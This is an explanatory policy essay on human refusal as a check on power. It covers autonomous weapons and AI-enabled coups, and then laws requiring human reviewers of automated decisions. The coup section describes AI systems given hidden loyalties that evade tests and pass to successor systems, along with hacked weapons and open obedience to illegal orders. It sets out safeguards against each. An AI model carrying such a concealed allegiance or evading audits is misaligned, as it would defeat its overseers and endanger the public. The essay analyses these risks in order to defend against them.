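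### How soldiers refuse

An individual soldier can desert, report sick or shoot over people's heads. One such refusal changes little, because another soldier can take over. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, found that peaceful campaigns against a regime make members of its security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, while desertion and switching sides are more common in violent campaigns. A likely reason is that a soldier facing a peaceful crowd can disobey by doing nothing, which is dangerous in a firefight.

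The effect is much larger when a whole unit refuses orders. A soldier risks a court martial by refusing alone but is fairly safe if everyone else refuses too, so each soldier's choice depends on what the others seem likely to do.

A commander who refuses an order can stop all the troops below from carrying it out. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Several commanders refused orders, and lawmakers voted to end martial law less than three hours after it began. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, an article by Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, says the refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe. Many of the troops were career special forces, so officers can refuse orders even when their troops are not conscripts.

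The fewer soldiers a ruler needs, the less the ruler is limited by soldiers' refusal. Suppose an army has twenty battalions, and each has a 20 per cent chance of obeying an order to seize parliament, whatever the others do. The chance that all twenty obey is practically zero. But if three battalions are enough, the chance that at least three obey is 79 per cent, though the plot then depends on the rest staying in their barracks.

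### Obedience and refusal in 1989 and 2011

In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded an army based near Beijing, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him, a military court sent him to prison for five years, and his troops went in without him. On the night of 3–4 June the Chinese military killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

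In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, past thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen. Some of the militiamen had refused to turn out, and local officials decided not to use force, perhaps partly because they doubted who would obey. In December, Romania's conscript army fired on demonstrators in Timișoara, then abandoned the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu within a week.

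The Arab uprisings of 2011 were just as mixed. Tunisia's army did not save President Ben Ali, although it is disputed whether its commander received an order to fire. Egypt's army also stood back, but the riot police, who were conscripts too, killed many protesters. In Syria many conscripts deserted, but enough troops obeyed to keep the government in power. The government relied heavily on units dominated by the president's Alawite minority. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy put down protests by its mostly Shia population with largely Sunni forces, many recruited abroad, and with help from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay on weapons and political systems, describes recruiting enforcers from a different ethnic group as an old strategy, and warns that autonomous weapons would make the same brutality possible on a large scale.

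### Whether conscripts are less willing to repress protest

People deciding whether to protest have to guess what the army will do, and they usually know whether it uses conscripts. Cebul and Grewal (2022), in *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*, quote a Tunisian activist who was confident in 2011 because "the soldiers are ordinary citizens coming from working-class districts". They tested this reasoning in an online experiment during Algeria's mass protests of 2019, reminding some respondents that the army consisted largely of conscripts. Those respondents expected less repression and said they were more willing to protest. They thought officers might defend the regime but expected conscripts to resist orders to attack.

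Cebul and Grewal also compared countries from 1945 to 2013. After adjusting for other likely causes, a nonviolent campaign was roughly twice as likely to begin in a given year in countries with conscription. Conscription was also associated with larger protests, more defections and more success. These findings are correlations, and the experiment measured what people said they would do.

The Algerians seem to have judged their army well. *Algeria's Uprising* (Grewal, Kilavuz and Kubinec 2019) reports an online survey of more than 9,000 people, including 1,700 military personnel. Soldiers and junior officers strongly supported the protests, while senior officers were much more critical, according to a summary in civilresistance.info's *Sharon Grewal*. The army responded relatively peacefully. But *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria* (Grewal 2023) points out that it had violently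 repressed protests in 1988. Algeria also had conscription in 1988, so the draft alone cannot explain the army's restraint in 2019.

*Divided loyalty* (Margulies and Johnson 2025), the most direct test, found that conscript armies were no less likely than other armies to use violence against protesters. It used daily records of more than 36,000 protest events in 168 countries between 1997 and 2015, and coded whether and how soldiers responded. It found only weak evidence that violence was less likely where a larger share of the population served. Governments with conscripts were also more likely to send soldiers against protesters, although the theory that conscription restrains governments predicts that they would hesitate.

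Both studies could be right. Protesters may expect a restraint that conscripts don't show. If that expectation brings out bigger crowds, the police will lose control and governments will call in the army more often. Rulers also choose which units to send. If they keep units they distrust in barracks, the soldiers on the streets will mostly obey, even though fear of refusal has limited the rulers' options. Most days of protest do not threaten a government's survival, so evidence from them may be of little use in understanding the rare days that do.

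These explanations are plausible, but nobody has confirmed them, and the evidence does not show that drafting soldiers makes them reluctant to shoot. There is better support for the broader claim that refusal matters, whoever the soldiers are. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, report that defection by security forces substantially raises a nonviolent campaign's chance of success. (Some soldiers probably defect because the regime is already losing, which would exaggerate the effect.)

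Rulers who fear their soldiers often have reason to. In *Military Defection*, Dahl (2016) found that security forces were more likely to defect when the ruler had taken many different precautions against a coup. Such rulers would have the most to gain from replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons.

### Railways, missiles and the mass army

Before railways, an army had to live largely off the land it crossed. Trains could supply millions of soldiers. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) argues that this made mass armies possible, and that precise long-range weapons later made them less useful. A state can now hit a target without assembling troops nearby, and assembled troops are easy to hit.

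They tested the argument on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, using only years when a country was at war. They first looked for changes in the size of armed forces after three dates.

| Period beginning | Change in number of troops | Change in share of population serving |
|---|---|---|
| 1789, the French Revolution | −24,000 (may be chance) | +0.3 points (may be chance) |
| 1859, first major use of railways in war | +2.0 million | +2.1 points |
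| 1970, modern cruise missiles | −1.2 million | −2.0 points |

Many other things changed around these dates, so Onorato and colleagues also measured each country's railways. Every additional 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more troops in wartime. A comparison within Britain supports the idea that supply was the reason. Trains are far more useful to soldiers than to sailors, and between 1813 and 1917 the army grew by 1,231 per cent while the navy grew by a little over 150 per cent. Every additional 10,000 kilometres of track also raised the predicted probability of universal conscription by about 9 percentage points. Track length did not predict conscription in general, which several states had used long before, usually while letting the rich avoid service.

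The evidence on missiles is much weaker. Countries with cruise missiles had smaller wartime forces, but the relationship disappears when the two world wars are excluded, and there have been few great-power wars since 1970. Missiles also did not significantly predict the end of universal conscription. Since 2015, several European countries have brought back the draft because they feared Russia, even though weapons were more precise than ever. Threat may therefore explain the size of armies at least as well as technology does.

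Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers more completely than missiles can. A missile can destroy a building, but it can't search a house, guard a prison or hold a street corner for a month, so a ruler with thousands of missiles still needs soldiers and police at home. Robots that could do those jobs would remove that need.

If autonomous weapons replaced soldiers, conscription would have no military purpose, and the French and Swiss experience suggests that voters seldom want it for civic reasons alone. Even if a parliament kept conscription to restrain future rulers, those rulers could still use the drones if every conscript refused to serve. To preserve the restraint, the law would have to make the weapons unusable without human cooperation, for example by requiring several people to arm them. But that might take only a few thousand technicians, who would not be a cross-section of the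 public.

Another loss would be political. Rulers once offered the vote partly to get willing recruits. Von Knebel expects that bargain to become obsolete if machines do most of the fighting, although governments may still need taxpayers to fund their wars. Von Knebel also considers whether autonomous weapons might spread to groups outside the state. Rulers might then still have to appease citizens who could fight back, but terrorists would have the same weapons.

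### How a few people could seize power with AI

Established democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that widespread military automation could remove this protection. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. It describes four ways of using them to take power by force:

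| Route | How it would work | Main safeguard proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | Weapons obey a head of state or general even when the order is illegal | No single person may command enough weapons for a coup |
| Secret loyalty | A developer hides an allegiance that tests fail to find | Independent audits, and several developers instead of one |
| Hacking | A small group with superior AI takes over or disables many weapons at once | The best AI secures military systems before they are widely deployed |
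| Secret army | AI designs and builds weapons without workers who could raise the alarm | Close government oversight of weapons development |

Open loyalty to a head of state seems the easiest to bring about, because the head of state is often the lawful commander of the armed forces and has a respectable reason to demand obedience. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president, without making clear which comes first if the president gives an illegal order.

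A secret loyalty in military AI could begin long before a military buys the system. The head of an AI company might order an obedient system to hide an allegiance in its successor, which would pass it on to later systems, including those that run weapons. Once in power, the plotters could use AI workers to break strikes and even to replace their own supporters, whereas a dictator today still has to keep some generals and officials content.

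Forethought's argument rests on scenarios and can't show how likely they are. A president would still need engineers, lawyers, officers and legislators to approve the weapons, and any of them could object. The chance to refuse would therefore come during the years of design and purchasing rather than on the day of the coup. Objecting is safer then, but the danger is easier to miss, because an ambiguous line in a specification is less alarming than an order to fire on a crowd.

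Readers of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* objected that robots are no better than soldiers at convincing people that a government is legitimate, and that a hostile population can sabotage a modern economy. The reply was that a ruler who lived off mines and automated factories would not need the population's help. One commenter thought robots could never secure the mines against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel it. Rulers have given such orders before, and one of the best reasons for having human soldiers is that they might refuse.

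### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Forethought's most general safeguard is to train AI systems to follow the law, including by refusing to take part in a coup. In some ways a machine could be better at this than a soldier, because it has no career to protect and can't be court-martialled. Identical copies would all respond in the same way. In the example of twenty battalions, a plotter had a 79 per cent chance of finding three that would obey. If all twenty were robots running the same software, and that software had a 20 per cent chance of obeying, the plotter's chance would fall to 20 per cent. But if the software obeyed, all twenty battalions would obey, and none would be left to intervene.

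Buying from several developers reduces that danger but makes it more likely that some of the weapons are disloyal. If each developer has a 10 per cent chance of having hidden a loyalty in its weapons, relying on one developer means a 10 per cent chance that the whole force is disloyal. With three independent developers who each supply a third, the chance that at least a third of the force is disloyal rises to 27 per cent, but the chance that at least two thirds is disloyal falls to about 3 per cent. This is an improvement only if the loyal weapons would stop the disloyal ones. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for a successful coup when they could keep other forces from intervening.

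Specifying which orders a machine should refuse is also hard. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a parliament may each claim that the law is on their side, and Forethought concedes that a machine may lack the context to judge. A leader could also use AI to write a persuasive legal justification for an order. Armies may not want weapons that dispute orders in the middle of a battle. Whoever controls the software updates could remove the refusals overnight, which is not possible with human soldiers.

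Human soldiers set a low standard for autonomous weapons to meet, since enough of them obeyed orders to shoot protesters in Beijing and in Syria for the killings to go ahead. But a machine that obeyed the law would not always do better. China's government had declared martial law before the Tiananmen killings, so such a machine might well have fired. General Xu disobeyed because he thought the order was wrong. A machine could have moral limits as well as legal ones, but a government that wants to shoot protesters is unlikely to buy it.

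Foreign rivals may not accept any of these limits. Von Knebel expects autocracies to be less reserved about using controversial weapons, and requiring a second signature before drones can act would not protect a democracy if the delay made it lose a war. Forethought takes this risk seriously in its later article and prefers safeguards that barely reduce military strength, such as geofencing, which means building weapons that will not work in certain places. A ban on use at home would hardly weaken a country that fights abroad, but it would seriously handicap Ukraine, which fights mostly on its own territory.

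### Rules on human judgment over force

AI already helps to choose targets and steer weapons. When jamming cuts the operator's signal, some drones in Ukraine can finish the attack by guiding themselves to the target, which a person has usually picked. Forethought's later article cites reports that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and for targeting in the conflict with Iran.

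According to the article, the only US rules specific to autonomous weapons are in a Pentagon directive, which the department could withdraw at any time. The 2023 version requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. There are no military rules specific to general-purpose AI models, according to the article, although these models could eventually command whole battalions. In 2023, the UN secretary-general and the head of the Red Cross called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but none is in force.

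A requirement for human judgment can prevent some mistakes without limiting a ruler's power. If a president personally orders robots to surround parliament, a human has exercised judgment and the requirement is met. It doesn't specify how many people must agree or whether any of them is free to refuse.

Forethought's later article addresses this more directly. It proposes capping the autonomous force that any one person can command and requiring several people to authorise its use. It also proposes keeping logs of the government's use of AI as official records, with automatic warnings to oversight bodies such as congressional committees. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has drawn Congress's attention to autonomous weapons and surveillance, and Congress could attach such rules to the defence bill it has to pass every year. A statute would be harder to withdraw than a directive,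 but officers and courts would still have to enforce it against the person commanding the weapons.

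## Laws that require a human worker or reviewer

Laws that require an attendant to pump petrol, a second person to crew a freight train or a doctor to write a prescription are justified mainly by safety, jobs and accuracy, rather than as checks on government power. Machines can compete directly with people on safety and accuracy, and they keep improving.

### Fuel pumps

CBS News reports that New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, under a law that cites the risk of fire. Oregon passed its own ban in 1951. Its legislators worried about fires and attendants' jobs, according to OPB's *Self-serve gas will be legal in Oregon when governor signs bill* (2023), and about drivers slipping on wet ground, according to Convenience Store News' *Oregon Lifts Ban on Self-Service Gas* (2023). Such bans require attendants to do work that customers would otherwise do for free.

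The fire argument lacks good data. American petrol stations have more than 4,000 fires a year, which kill three people on average. But nearly half involve no vehicle, and records of fires at the pump do not separate drivers' mistakes from faulty equipment. Drivers in 48 states were already pumping their own fuel when Oregon gave up its ban, so any added danger is probably small.

In 2016, Oregon allowed self-service gas at night in counties of up to 40,000 people. It loosened the rule further there in 2018 and repealed its ban on self-service on 4 August 2023. Patrick Brennan, an analyst for the legislature, recorded that members had discussed station owners' difficulty hiring attendants, and that the state had already lifted the ban during emergencies. Stations must still staff at least half of their open pumps, according to Fox Business' *Oregon lawmakers vote to end ban on self-serve gas*.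 The price must be the same with or without an attendant, according to a summary by the Oregon Legislature, so drivers who serve themselves help to pay for the attendants.

The economist Vitor Melo compared daily prices in the small counties with those in larger ones, before and after the 2018 change. Prices fell by 4.4 cents a gallon where self-service became legal, saving a household with three drivers about $90 a year, according to Reason's *Study*. The motoring organisation AAA disputes that the ban had much effect on prices. Its spokeswoman said in East Oregonian's *AAA* (2023) that prices across the western region have historically been the country's highest, although only Oregon banned self-service.

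The two views are compatible, because a difference of 4.4 cents a gallon would be too small to detect in a comparison of whole states. It is less than 1 per cent of the $5.39 a gallon that a station in Vancouver, Washington, across the river from Portland, charged for petrol in June 2023. The difference may also be smaller in cities, where a busy station can spread an attendant's wage over more gallons than a rural one can.

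New Jersey still bans self-service gas, and a July 2026 poll found that about 64 per cent of voters support the ban (Antonelli, 2026, *Fugheddaboudit! Polls show New Jersey drivers still don't want to pump*). A senator introduced another repeal bill in January 2026, but the Assembly's speaker, Craig Coughlin, has ruled out a vote for as long as he holds the post, warning that thousands of jobs would be lost (Lakewood Alerts, *New Jersey Assembly Leader Slams Door on Self-Serve Gas Push*). The ban seems to last because it costs each driver only a few cents and lets them stay in the car.

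### Two people on a train

American railways cut the average crew from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s. The engineer drives, while the conductor manages the train and deals with anything unusual. Some railways now run trains with only an engineer.

In July 2013 a crude-oil train with a one-person crew ran away and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. The engineer had parked it for the night and left, and the brakes did not hold. Canadian investigators could not establish whether a second crew member would have prevented the disaster.

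The Federal Railroad Administration, the American rail safety regulator, proposed a rule requiring two-person train crews in 2016. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 because accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe, then adopted a rule in 2024 after a court threw out the withdrawal. The rule requires two crew members by default, according to *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit's ruling on the railways' challenge. Smaller railways may keep established one-person operations, or start new ones that carry no hazardous materials, if they notify the regulator and meet some safety conditions. The largest railways need approval, and to get it they must show that one person would be at least as safe as two.

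The regulator still had no accident statistics showing that a second person makes trains safer. It relied on research into the job's mental demands and on the fact that an automatic braking system does not perform eight of the conductor's safety functions. It also had many first-hand accounts, including one from a former engineer about a small child on the track who did not react to the horn or the bell. The conductor ran out onto the nose of the engine and gave the child a visual warning.

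The regulator also cited a rise of more than 40 per cent in the rate of accidents caused by human error between 2013 and 2022. This is weak evidence, because most trains had two people on board throughout that period. Judge Elizabeth Branch objected in her dissent that the regulator had not linked these accidents to crew size. But waiting for better statistics is also risky. If one-person crews raised the rate of catastrophic derailments from one per million journeys to one and a half, the increase might not be detectable even after several million journeys.

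The railways argued that the rule's largest cost was the wages they would otherwise save, and that the approval standard was "virtually impossible to satisfy". The regulator put the cost at $6.6 million over ten years. Most of the judges dismissed the railways' objection as speculation, because any railway can apply for approval to use one person. If the regulator rejects nearly every application, the railways will lose the wage savings, as they argued.

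On 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one, and it remains in force. The Trump administration had defended the rule, which dates from the Biden administration, and BLET, the engineers' union, thanked the Trump administration for doing so. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* gave the opposing argument that one-person crews have been running safely.

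### What European law counts as a human decision

A conductor has duties whether or not the machinery works. Many newer laws require a person only to review software's decisions, a job that is much easier to do badly.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human look at the decision, and can contest it.

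The word "solely" tempts organisations to add a human who does nothing. European regulators have said that this does not work, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. Two courts have since applied the rule strictly:

- In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA said that the banks made the decisions. The court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.
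- The same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had checked the cases. The court found no proof that their part was more than symbolic, noting that Uber had not shown what qualifications they had and that nobody had spoken to the drivers.

The SCHUFA ruling matters more in the long run because its test is what determined the result, rather than the job title of whoever signs the letter.

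Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, credit and public benefits, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Another article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not generally require a person to approve every decision. However, when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

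Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to delay this until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission has also proposed making it easier for companies to automate decisions under Article 22. Britain loosened its version of Article 22 in 2025 and now allows most fully automated decisions as long as people can ask for human intervention afterwards.

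### Whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

A reviewer can improve the results only by overturning the software's wrong decisions. Suppose software decides 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 90 right. If a reviewer overturns four wrong decisions and eight right ones, accuracy falls from 90 to 86 per cent. Reviewers help only if more than half of the decisions they overturn were wrong, and that gets harder as the software improves because there are fewer mistakes to find.

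In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination tended to beat both.

Human reviewers can defer heavily to a machine's suggestions, even when they are wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to about 45 per cent.

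But people may defer to any confident adviser. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran experiments in the Netherlands, some with civil servants, and found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert.

Reviewers in real offices have less time than participants in laboratory studies. From 2014 Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, according to the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon. Some cited lack of time or fear of their supervisors. In the United States, ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims flagged by software over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account. If the figure is right,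 the doctors could not have read the medical files, and their participation was nominal.

A low override rate can also mean that the software was right, so a better test is to insert known mistakes and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports do this by projecting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary bags to see whether the screener notices.

### Who takes the blame

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies make matters worse because the promise of a human check reassures the public and lets an agency adopt software it could not otherwise justify. He adds that when something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can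 blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Its software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. The driver had been streaming a television show and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was plainly at fault, but Uber had given one person the job of watching a machine that rarely needed help, and people are bad at doing that for hours.

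Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. The public could then accept or reject the plan. American railways already face a version of the first requirement.

The best reply to Green is that some reviewers do catch mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-protection hotline decide which reports to investigate, with the help of a risk score. A technical fault once made the system show them some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form their own view, and they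 were used to making such decisions themselves.

Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied the same hotline and estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went to investigation. With the staff deciding, the gap was 9 points. This shows that the staff had real influence, though not that their decisions were more accurate.

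The order of work matters too. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested ways of making people think before accepting an AI suggestion, such as having them decide before seeing it. In the study of 199 people, participants followed wrong suggestions less often with these methods than when they simply received the suggestion with an explanation. However, participants liked these methods least. Real review is slow and somewhat annoying, so an organisation that bought software to save time will be tempted to drop it.

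Green's criticism therefore applies to most review as organisations now practise it, but not to all human review. If a law asks only for a human, it gets reviewers who rarely overrule the machine, like the Polish clerks. To get reviewers who catch some of the machine's errors, as the Pennsylvania hotline workers did, it has to fund time and independent information for them and protect those who disagree with the machine.

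### Utah's shrinking mandate

Utah law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but a state office can waive such rules for companies that want to test AI. On 5 October 2026 a company called Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. Adults pay $4.99 a month, answer questions and scan their faces. The AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance. The company described three stages, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026):

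| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians separately approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a stricter schedule, with daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. Under either schedule, the requirement for a human is meant to be temporary. The company moves to the next stage if physicians agree with the AI at least 95 per cent of the time, no patient has a serious adverse event and the state approves in writing.

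Making the company earn its independence is better than granting it on the first day, but the tests are easier to pass than they look. Physicians who see the AI's answer first may go along with it, as the radiologists did, so their agreement doesn't show that the answer is right. Even if none of 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 3 per cent. One of the physicians overseeing the pilot, Zaid Fadul, is the company's chief medical adviser. Inserting some deliberately wrong prescriptions would show whether the physicians were really checking.

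In the third stage, the sample can reveal the overall error rate, as an election audit does, but it cannot correct the prescriptions it leaves out. If the AI issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and one in 200 was wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain no mistakes about 60 per cent of the time. That may be acceptable for acne cream, because a patient with a rash has less to lose than one with a heart condition. Fadul argued in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that dermatologists should spend their time on melanoma.

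Utah's earlier pilot involves more serious illnesses. In January 2026 the state let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10 per cent after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the agreement only after the system was live, asked the state to suspend the pilot. Its members warned that each renewal needs a clinician's judgement, because patients can otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

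The state refused. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a licensed physician reviewed every refill. Green warned about this kind of reassurance, and it will no longer be true by the final phase, when physicians will review only a random sample.

Utah has handled liability better. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to exclude its liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause. The company therefore can't use those terms to leave an injured patient with only the reviewer to sue. But the state cannot waive federal law, and Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, has asked whether the system is a medical device that needs federal approval.

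### A conference that asks for more from people

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every paper submitted to its 2027 edition to have a video in which an author explains the work. The programme committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that it introduced this rule because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may still use AI.

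The video is meant to ensure that at least one person understands the result and can answer for it. It does little to establish whether the proof is correct, which software can increasingly check. Better AI does not weaken the reason for the video, whereas each month of good results in Utah weakens the case for having a physician check acne prescriptions.

The requirement takes little effort but is fairly weak, since an author could read out a script that AI wrote. A live interview would be harder to fake. But the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice the usual number, and a 15-minute interview for each would take more than 400 hours.
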